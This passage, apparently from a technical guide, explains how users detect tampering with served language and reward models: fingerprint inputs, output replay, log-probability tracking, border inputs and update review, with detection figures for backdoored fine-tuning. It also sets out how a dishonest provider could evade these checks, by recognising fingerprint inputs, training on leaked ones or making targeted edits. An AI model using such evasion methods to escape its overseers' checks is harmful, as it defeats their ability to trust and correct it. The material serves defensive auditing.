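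$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^{\top}$$

The first part averages to zero for the same reason. What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_\theta(y)\left(\Delta \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(y)\right)^2$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of $(\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^{\top}$. The bracket on the right is the amount by which the perturbation moves a token's log probability. Large gradients allow large movements, so they make small perturbations easier to see. If Δ has length ρ and points in a random direction among $d$ weights, the average divergence is $\rho^2/2d$ times the trace of $F$, the sum of its diagonal entries.

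Suppose only two tokens are possible and the perturbation changes the difference between their log probabilities by 0.1. If both started at 50%, one rises to 52.5% and the divergence is about 0.00125. Detecting this rise from sampled tokens alone takes about 2,500 of them, for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one token started at 99%, the same change of 0.1 produces a divergence 25 times smaller. A scalar reward model outputs its score directly, and a shift of 0.1 in that score would be obvious from a single run at the noise level assumed earlier.

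### RESF and its two-stage test

Calculating the trace of $F$ for a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster substitute based on the entropy of the next token, $H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The trace of $F$ is at least $(\|\nabla H\| / \log V)^2$, where $\nabla H$ is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the weights and $V$ is the vocabulary size, so an input with a steep entropy gradient also has a large trace.

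Such an input may still cause false alarms if the unaltered model's answers vary a lot, so the search also penalises the entropy itself:

$$J(x) = \left\|\nabla_\theta H(x)\right\|_2 - \lambda H(x)$$

The two terms conflict because a nearly certain output barely moves. With only two possible tokens, the first term is largest when one has a probability of about 82%. It is zero at an exact tie, even though the Fisher information for a given gradient is highest there. Some methods for monitoring a service look for such ties. In practice, both terms help. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, testing with one input found using the full formula detected a fully fine-tuned model 89% of the time, compared with 64% without the penalty and 43% with the penalty alone.

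The search first adjusts the continuous vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, then replaces them with real tokens. For each finished input, the team records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. To check the service, the team submits the same input up to 100 times and looks at the first token of each answer.

The test has to allow for the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A different temperature raises all the recorded probabilities to the same power and rescales them to sum to 1. If the recorded probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, squaring and rescaling them gives 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can change their order, so an observed split of 60%, 10% and 30% points to a cause other than temperature.

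The test therefore has two parts. First, it raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears suspiciously early. For example, if such tokens have a total probability of 0.1%, it raises an alarm if one appears in the first 11 answers. Second, from the 30th answer on, it finds the temperature that best fits the observed tokens, then uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed and expected counts, to check whether the remaining difference is too large. It repeats this second check after every answer, up to 71 times, and divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 71 to compensate.

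Hu and colleagues tried this on five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In their best-known result, which is for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five fingerprint inputs detected a change 98.8% of the time after only ten steps of fine-tuning on data that contained a backdoor. A single input detected the same change 37.65% of the time. Across the five models, false-alarm rates were 0.24% to 1.52% with one input and 0.01% to 0.54% with five.

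Oddly, five inputs produced fewer false alarms than one. If any of five independent inputs could trigger the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1.52% per input would give 7.4% overall, and a detection rate of 37.65% per input would give 91%. The reported false-alarm rate for five inputs is lower than this and the detection rate is higher, so a team should measure the false-alarm rate of its own rule for combining inputs.

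*RESF* sets its theoretical limit on false alarms too low. It puts the chance of seeing any token other than the most likely one at no more than the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For two equally likely tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000, this formula gives a limit of 6%, but the true chance is 50%. The entropy alone is a valid limit, which is 69% in this case. The measured false-alarm rates don't depend on the incorrect formula.

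### ESF and SDBF

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) simplified the search further in *ESF*. A model's last layer multiplies the hidden state by its weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights grows with the norm of the hidden state. They therefore looked for inputs that make this norm as large as possible, and argued that sensitivity in one layer correlates with sensitivity in the others. For a model with 7 billion weights, finding one input took 147 seconds, compared with 509 seconds when they used the gradients of all layers.

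The ESF test is also simpler. It records the 50 most likely tokens for each input and raises an alarm if the service returns any other token. It needs only one answer per input, whereas RESF may need 100. The test uses inputs whose hidden states are far apart, to cover different parts of the model.

The table shows the range of detection rates across the same five models.

| Change to the model | RESF, one input | RESF, five inputs | ESF, one input | ESF, five inputs |
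|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary data | 75–88% | over 99.9% | 72–100% | 100% |
| LoRA, ordinary data | 32–64% | 98–100% | 56–80% | 99.8–100% |
| Full fine-tuning, backdoor | 76–89% | over 99.9% | 76–100% | 100% |
| LoRA, backdoor | 35–55% | 96–100% | 63–87% | 99.8–100% |
| Conversion to 8 bits | 38–82% | 97–100% | 43–66% | 99–100% |
| Conversion to 4 bits | 62–86% | over 99.9% | 56–81% | 99.6–100% |

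ESF produced no false alarms when the service chose from at most 50 tokens. When it chose from 100, a single input raised a false alarm 11.2% of the time. A team can avoid these false alarms by recording at least as many tokens as the service may choose from.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to classifiers that reveal only a label. It places fingerprint inputs near steep decision boundaries, where a small change to the weights is most likely to switch the label, and reports better detection with less overhead than earlier methods. For a service that reveals only which of two responses its reward model scores higher, the closest equivalent to these inputs would be pairs of responses with nearly equal scores.

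### What the detection rates mean for a targeted change

The theory behind these methods assumes that the direction of the perturbation is random or convenient for the checker. *VerIDeep* replaces the unknown perturbation with the length of the gradient, which is valid only as an average over directions. ESF's theorem explicitly assumes that the perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction. RESF's guarantee holds if the perturbation points in the direction that lowers the recorded token's probability fastest. A targeted change need not satisfy any of these assumptions.

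With a scalar head, the shift in a response's score depends on the angle between the perturbation and the hidden state as well as on their lengths. Suppose someone adds a perturbation of length 0.01 to the head, in the direction that favours responses recommending a certain product. A fingerprint input has a hidden state of length 128, twice the usual length, but its cosine with that direction is only 0.05, so its score shifts by 128 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.064. An ordinary response that recommends the product has a length of 64 and a cosine of 0.9, so its score shifts by 0.576, nine times as much. If the noise is 0.002, both shifts are easy to detect. If the fingerprint input's cosine were 0.001, its score would shift by only 0.0013, and the team would need dozens of runs to detect the change.

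The experiments don't settle how well fingerprint inputs detect targeted changes. The closest test used backdoored models, but the researchers made these by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, only 500 of which contained the trigger. RESF and ESF detected the backdoored models about as often as they detected models fine-tuned on ordinary data, which suggests that the tests mostly picked up broad side effects of fine-tuning. Detection rates also tended to be lower when training changed fewer weights. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one RESF input detected the backdoor 89% of the time after full fine-tuning, 62% when only the last three layers changed and 42% after LoRA.

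Nobody seems to have published a test of fingerprint inputs on a reward model. The method should be easier to apply to a scalar score than to sampled text, since the team can search directly for inputs whose score has a steep gradient and doesn't need the entropy penalty. Searching for pairs of responses whose score gap has a steep gradient would be better still, because a shift common to both responses usually doesn't matter.

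Until such tests exist, a team should use fingerprint inputs alongside ordinary responses on the subjects where a change would do the most harm. Fingerprint inputs are good at detecting retraining, compression and substitution, and the ordinary responses help detect narrow edits that affect those subjects. The team can test the combination by making harmless narrow edits to copies of its own model, such as adding a slight preference for one spelling.

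### Why fingerprint inputs have to stay secret

A dishonest service that recognises a fingerprint input can answer it with the original model and use the altered one for everything else. Most fingerprint inputs are easy to recognise because they look like gibberish. In Bai and colleagues' ESF experiments, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, was about 20 for ordinary text and over 5 million for unrestricted fingerprint inputs. Requiring the inputs to stay close to natural text lowered it to 66, but a single input then detected only 27.6% of changes, while five detected 93.4%. Spreading the tokens of RESF inputs over a longer passage of natural text reduced their perplexity from 5,729 to 32. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves that this trade-off is general, because the more an input's sensitivity exceeds that of genuine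 inputs, the easier it is to tell apart from them.

Fingerprint inputs can also leak. The ESF paper assumes that an adversary has obtained half of the inputs and trained the altered model to give the expected answers to them. The detection rate of a single leaked input fell to zero, while the inputs that had stayed secret worked almost as well as before. A team should therefore store its inputs away from the service and treat each one as leaked once it has been sent.

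Replacing the inputs takes time. Producing 100 RESF inputs for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two GPUs, or roughly five minutes each. At five inputs a day, 100 would last 20 days. An announced update makes all the remaining inputs useless because, as He and colleagues point out, the method can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering.

A team that uses a reward model for training can hide its checks among the large numbers of responses it already sends to the service for scoring. It can recalculate any of those scores afterwards with the reference copy, so no response has to look unusual, and the service's operator can't know in advance which scores the team will check.

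### Checking outputs the service has already produced

The same approach works for text. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to check whether a provider ran the model it claimed to run. A provider normally draws tokens at random, so two runs of the same model can produce different texts, but the randomness comes from a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it.

The most common method of drawing a token works as follows. The model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The software adds a random number $g$, generated from the seed and multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker feeds the provider's text into the reference copy and calculates the same totals. If the provider's token is $t^*$ and the checker's is $\hat t$, the difference is

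$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. The difference is zero if the tokens match, as over 98% did in honest runs. If the two totals are 5.00 and 4.98, numerical noise could easily have reversed their order. If they are 5.0 and 3.5, noise is a poor explanation. The checker caps very large differences and averages over many tokens.

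To set the alarm threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered model on two types of GPU and with different ways of dividing the work between GPUs. They left out one program that ran the unaltered model because its noise was as large as the effect of storing intermediate results in 8 bits. If they had included it, the test would have missed changes of that size. A team that faces this choice can set a separate threshold for each program instead of one wide threshold for all.

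Token-DiFR detected conversion to 4 bits from 300 tokens with an ROC AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When only the intermediate results were stored in 8 bits, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, which had 30 billion weights, the standard test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the hardware matched, but not when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

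The provider has to let the checker set the seed. If it doesn't, the checker can set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, but a dishonest provider could then behave honestly only at that setting. Reward models that write out their reasoning produce text, so Token-DiFR applies to them directly. For a scalar reward model, the checker only needs to compare the scores.

Other methods compare the model's internal numbers. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden state once every 32 tokens and encodes them in 258 bytes. The checker recalculates them and counts the values that differ in magnitude. Honest runs with different GPUs or different software for the attention layers differed in at most 28 of the 128 values. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed nearly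 all of them. With the threshold at 38, the method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect.

Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the whole hidden state by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected conversion to 4 bits from just two tokens. Neither method proves that the model wrote the text, since a provider could produce it another way and then calculate the model's hidden states for it. Combining them with Token-DiFR solves this problem.

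Both methods miss edits made only to a reward model's scalar head, because those edits leave the hidden state unchanged. Comparing the final score as well fixes this.

These experiments covered compression, sampling errors, altered prompts and substituted models, but not targeted edits. Replaying real scores still has an advantage over fingerprint inputs because it checks the responses that affect the policy. Suppose a training run scores a million responses and a targeted change affects 100 of them. If the team recalculates a random 1% of the scores, it has a 63% chance of including at least one affected response, and if it recalculates 5%, the chance is 99.4%.

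At the noise level assumed earlier, the team could raise an alarm whenever a recalculated score differs from the original by more than 0.015. Across 50,000 scores, this gives about a 1% chance of a false alarm if the noise is normally distributed. The alarm would catch an affected score that has moved by 0.02 about 96% of the time. Real noise may produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the team should first replay 50,000 scores from an honest run.

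All of this requires the reference weights, which the owner of a private reward model may not want to share. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes attaching to each reward a cryptographic proof that it came from the declared model, without revealing the computation. Its threat model includes outdated or cheaper models substituted for the declared one, and rewards that don't come from the computation in the proof. Such a proof could expose even a targeted edit made after the owner committed to the weights. It doesn't show that the declared model is unbiased or well trained, so someone still has to examine it before the owner commits to it. Proofs of this kind have also been slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that an earlier system needed about half an hour for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights, which is impractical for every score in a training run but feasible for occasional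 spot checks.

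## Monitoring a model that someone else serves

Many people who rely on a model don't have its weights and can only send requests to a service. They can't hash the weights or calculate what an answer should have been. They can still compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones, if they saved some before anything changed.

### Unannounced changes in 2025

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X changed unexpectedly three times, each time because of its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that in February users found a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had left the prompt open to inspection, and it removed the instruction after users complained. In May, Grok began to bring up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that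 somebody had circumvented its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In July, a code update accidentally restored old instructions. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

These changes didn't involve the weights, so a hash of the weights would not have changed. xAI now publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025). Outsiders can compare the published versions, but they can't confirm that the running chatbot uses them.

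Faults in serving software can take weeks to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from August 5 and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler error sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its production systems.

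A user who sent ten separate requests had an 8% chance of encountering the routing fault when it affected 0.8% of traffic, and an 83% chance when it affected 16%.

A provider can make such changes without changing the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days, all under the same name. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers, the system fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. None of the six, including the dated versions that are supposed to stay the same, was stable enough to tie a safety finding to one fixed system.

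### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. A user collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the service, then tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Comparing the service with its earlier self can show that it has changed, but not that it was running the correct model originally.

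The test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. Let $\bar k_{PP}$ be the average count for two reference answers, $\bar k_{QQ}$ for two new answers and $\bar k_{PQ}$ for one of each. The distance is

$$D = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

which is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the difference between two distributions. If the model hasn't changed, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. If answers from the same set agree at 12 positions on average but old and new answers agree at only 9, then $D$ is 6.

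Gao and colleagues tested models with 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten 50-token answers to each prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that few users would care about. It also detected a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. Full fine-tuning evidently has side effects well outside its subject that unrelated prompts can reveal, but a narrow edit may have far fewer.

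In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that did not match Meta's weights at either of two common precisions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A change that affects only some requests is much harder to detect this way, because $D$ shrinks with the square of the affected share. If a tenth of the answers come from a different model, $D$ is a hundredth of what a complete replacement would produce. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test with higher power against partial replacement, but it needs a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) simulates providers that replace as little as 5% of their answers. Users without a local copy can read the most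 unusual individual answers, since a stray Thai word in an English reply is easy to notice even when the averages barely change.

### Log-probability tracking

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. A log probability gives a token's probability directly, whereas a single sampled token reveals little about it. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on these log probabilities. It sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output.

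The user sends the prompt $N$ times in each of two periods and averages every token's log probability over each period. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ different tokens appear in total, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Services return log probabilities for only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some answers. The method then fills in the lowest log probability in that answer, which is an upper bound on the missing token's value.

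Suppose there are two tokens, and their averages move from −0.50 to −0.53 and from −1.20 to −1.13. Then $S$ is 0.05. Batching and mixed hardware make log probabilities fluctuate, so the user has to find out how often noise alone would produce such a value. A permutation test does this by pooling all $2N$ answers, splitting them at random into two groups of $N$, and calculating $S$ again. After $B$ random splits, the p-value is

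$$\hat p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \ge S\}$$

which is the share of splits that gave a value at least as large as the real one. If 3 of 1,000 splits reach 0.05, the p-value is 0.003.

The shuffling is fair only if the old and new answers would be interchangeable on an unchanged service. If the old answers all came at night and the new ones at midday, a difference in server load could look like a change to the model. Spreading each set over a full day avoids this.

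A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights that the model uses for every input. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, raised the ROC AUC by only about one percentage point. Access to log probabilities is a more serious limitation. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 returned them.

### The TinyChange comparison

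TinyChange, the same researchers' benchmark, makes 58 altered versions of a model at graded levels of difficulty. Some have had between 1 and 512 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning. Others have had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed, or random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied these changes to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered models. They mixed the test prompts with ordinary requests to reproduce the noise of a busy server, and took ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared.

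They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a common test of knowledge.

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and MMLU overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate overall, but it clearly costs less and was better at finding small changes. When some of a model's weights were removed, equality testing needed half of them to be missing to reach an AUC of 0.9. The MMLU questions needed a sixteenth to be missing, and log-probability tracking needed a thousandth or less.

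The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour. At that rate, collecting ten new answers to a prompt takes ten hours. Collecting ten every hour costs ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

All three methods did poorly on LoRA, which moves the weights much less than full fine-tuning. The smallest changes left hardly anything to detect, and missing them may do no harm. Longer LoRA training is the practical concern, because it can alter behaviour substantially while moving the weights only a short distance. TinyChange also contains no targeted changes, so its results don't show how well any of these methods would detect one. Users can partly make up for this by adding prompts on the subjects they care about to the single-letter prompt.

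### Monitoring real services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in all. They compared each day's answers with those of the day before. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

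They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on models with public weights, whose users might have expected the most stability. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what caused them. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

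The count probably misses many small changes. A value of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of 2.7, far more than the change from a single training step, which the method could detect in the laboratory. Comparing neighbouring days can also miss a new version that a provider introduces over several weeks, because each day differs little from the one before. A second comparison, with answers saved on the day the user approved the service, would catch it.

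Other rules accumulate evidence over many checks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a running statistic $W_t$ that raises an alarm when it first exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\}$$

A higher $b$ produces fewer false alarms but delays the true ones. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) accumulate evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 when the service hasn't changed. If each new e-value meets this condition whatever the earlier ones were, their running product has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 on an unchanged service.

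Leshin and colleagues' system sends 800 short requests every few hours and needs only the text of the answers. In trials, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and conversion to 8 bits at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On real services, one provider of the open model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none.

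### Why near-ties are so sensitive

Most services return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a single token of text almost as informative as log probabilities. The method is to find border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by $g$. At temperature $T$, the model picks the leading token with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, which is 50% when the logits are tied. If a small change to the weights moves the gap from zero to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, and detecting that difference would take a very large number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001 the probability rises to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

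The general result concerns a weight perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction $h$. At temperature $\tau$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z\, h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

where $J_z$ contains the rates at which the logits change with the weights and $p$ the token probabilities. It is the Fisher information along a single direction. For small perturbations and many samples, the best possible test with false-alarm rate α misses the change with probability $\Phi(Q_\alpha - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR})$, where $n$ is the number of sampled tokens, Φ is the normal distribution function and $Q_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% rate.

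With two tokens, the formula reduces to $\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2/\tau^2$, where $a$ is the rate at which the perturbation changes the gap. If the tokens are equally likely and the perturbation moves the gap by 0.01, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 250,000 samples at a temperature of 1, 2,500 at 0.1 and 25 at 0.01.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the leading tokens are tied. Otherwise, the leading token soon has nearly all the probability, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows. The table shows $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ for $a = 1$.

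| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |

Chauvin and colleagues show in their phase-transition theorem that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the ratio grows without bound, provided that $h^{\top} J_z^{\top} \Sigma_{\mathcal M} J_z h$ is not zero, where $\Sigma_{\mathcal M}$ is Σ with the probability divided equally among the tied tokens.

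This condition fails only when the perturbation moves all the tied logits at the same rate, which leaves the tie intact. The paper proves that the condition holds for almost every direction. Changing only the final layer can raise one tied token's logit and not another's, so the expression can't be zero for every direction. The directions where it is zero form a lower-dimensional set, like a plane in three-dimensional space, so a direction drawn at random has zero probability of being in it.

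That is reassuring about random noise but less so about targeted changes. Somebody who knows the border inputs could choose an edit that preserves the ties, and an edit to one subject may hardly affect unrelated prompts. A nonzero effect can also be extremely small. In the theorem, lowering the temperature without limit compensates for this, but on a real server, run-to-run noise keeps both tokens appearing until the gap has shifted by more than the noise. Users can reduce these risks by keeping their border inputs private and looking for some of them among prompts on sensitive subjects.

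### Border inputs in practice

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make them fairly common. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different first tokens as border inputs. They then collect 50 reference answers for each border input. They found at least one on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after a longer search that included reasoning models.

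The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two periods. This rule is unusable with three new answers per prompt, because an unchanged tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The experiments therefore averaged the difference between the old and new token frequencies over five border inputs. The simple rule becomes usable with ten new answers per prompt, which lowers its false-alarm rate to about 0.2% per prompt if the tie is even and the answers are independent.

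On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of about 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. After a single step of full fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. Model equality testing, also at temperature zero, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88 overall. Log-probability tracking was slightly better than both, so it remains the first choice for services that support it.

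The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The researchers counted a change only if behaviour was stable for at least four days before and after it, so they would have missed one as brief as Grok's 16-hour change in July. Checking more often and requiring a shorter stable period would catch brief changes but also produce more false alarms.

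A change usually breaks the ties that revealed it, so the user may then have to search for new border inputs. Leshin and colleagues use a fixed set of prompts partly to avoid this search.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these methods means the service's outputs have changed, but the cause may have nothing to do with the weights. When Leshin and colleagues flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a minor edit to the tokenizer.

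An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. Gao and colleagues compared their distance $D$ with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs of models gave very different answers but had similar accuracy. After an alarm, users should therefore rerun the evaluations they based their approval on and ask the provider what happened at the time of the change.

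The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that tunes a new version to reproduce the old answers to prompts that auditors are likely to send. A provider can easily recognise a check that sends the letter "x" every hour. One defence is to save answers to several thousand ordinary prompts at the start and use a few of those prompts for each check, without repeating any. Providers can also unintentionally make cheap checks harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

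Users should also monitor the product they use. Grok's prompts were altered on X, and a check of xAI's separate service for developers might not have detected the change.

### A reward service that returns scores

The formula for $S$ also works for a reward model with a scalar head if saved responses replace tokens and average scores replace average log probabilities. The team scores the same set of responses ten times when it approves the service and ten times at each check. In the permutation test, it should keep the scores from each round together, since they may share an error.

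Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.002 and the team has saved 20 responses. On an unchanged service, $S$ is about 0.0007 and rarely exceeds 0.001. If every score moves by 0.002, $S$ rises to about 0.002, which is clear evidence of a change. The team should subtract each prompt's average shift before drawing conclusions about training.

Since $S$ is an average, a targeted change can barely move it, so the team should also check the largest shift in any single response's score. With ten scores on each side, an alarm threshold of 0.004 gives about a 1% chance of a false alarm across 1,000 responses, and it would easily catch a single response whose score had risen by 0.02.

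The team should look at individual scores as well as the average. If one server in ten runs an outdated model that scores a response 0.02 higher, the average moves by only 0.002, but a score from that server lies ten standard deviations from the rest. The team can also cover many more inputs by resubmitting responses from earlier training runs among the new ones.

### A reward service that returns only rankings

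If the service reports only which response scored higher, an auditor can't see the size of the score gap. The auditor can then use pairs with nearly equal scores as border inputs, relying on run-to-run noise instead of temperature to vary the result.

At the same noise level as before, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.0028. If two responses are exactly tied, each wins half the time, and a change that moves the gap by 0.001 raises one response's share to 64%. Detecting this takes about 100 comparisons, against 63 if the service returned scores, assuming the team already knows the old average precisely. The team therefore loses little by seeing only rankings when the responses are tied. For a pair with a gap of 0.01, the same change raises the winner's share only from 99.98% to 99.995%, which is practically impossible to detect.

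The team can find near-ties by submitting many pairs of responses three times each and keeping the pairs whose order varies. If the service is deterministic, the order never varies, so the team can instead edit a response in small steps until its rank changes and save the versions from just before and after the change. Any later reversal shows that something has changed.

Rankings also don't show which of the two responses moved. The team can recover some of this information by saving a set of reference responses with closely spaced scores and comparing each test response with all of them. If a test response now ranks above three reference responses that used to rank above it, its score has risen relative to theirs by roughly the range of scores it passed. To detect a targeted change, the reference set has to include responses on the affected subject, since an edit that favours one product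 may leave the order of all other responses unchanged.

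## Reviewing an announced update

An announced update always changes a model's hash, and a signature shows who released the new version but not what they changed. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) point out in *WIP*, a draft on edited face recognition models, that somebody could time an edit to coincide with an update. The team therefore has to check whether the update made the announced changes and no others.

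Suppose the publisher of a shared reward model announces version 2, fine-tuned from version 1 to stop the model favouring long answers. A team with both files can start with quick, exact checks and then move on to slower ones that require judgement.

### Matching the file to its training record

A useful training record contains the hashes of the starting weights, the training data and the finished file. It also lists the software version, the training settings and the matrices that training was allowed to change. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning. The client and the provider sign the settings and the hashes of the base model and dataset before training starts, so the provider can't change them afterwards to fit the result.

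The team checks that the recorded starting hash matches version 1 and that the final hash matches the file it received. If the publisher has no record, the team should treat version 2 as a new model and evaluate it from scratch.

Lineage tools can partly replace a missing record. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit estimates whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security reports that it compares five features of the weights, including the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and the cosine between corresponding layers. It classified 96.4% of 111 test pairs correctly and identified every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy as related to the original.

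A tampered copy of version 1 would get a high score, just as an honest version 2 would, because both share version 1's origin. The tool can show that a publisher started from a different model than it claimed, but to look for tampering, the team has to examine the difference between the two versions.

### The difference, layer by layer

The team subtracts each matrix of version 1 from the corresponding matrix of version 2. What it should find depends on how the publisher made the update:

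| Announced change | What the difference should look like |
|---|---|
| New scalar head only | Every other matrix is identical to the last bit |
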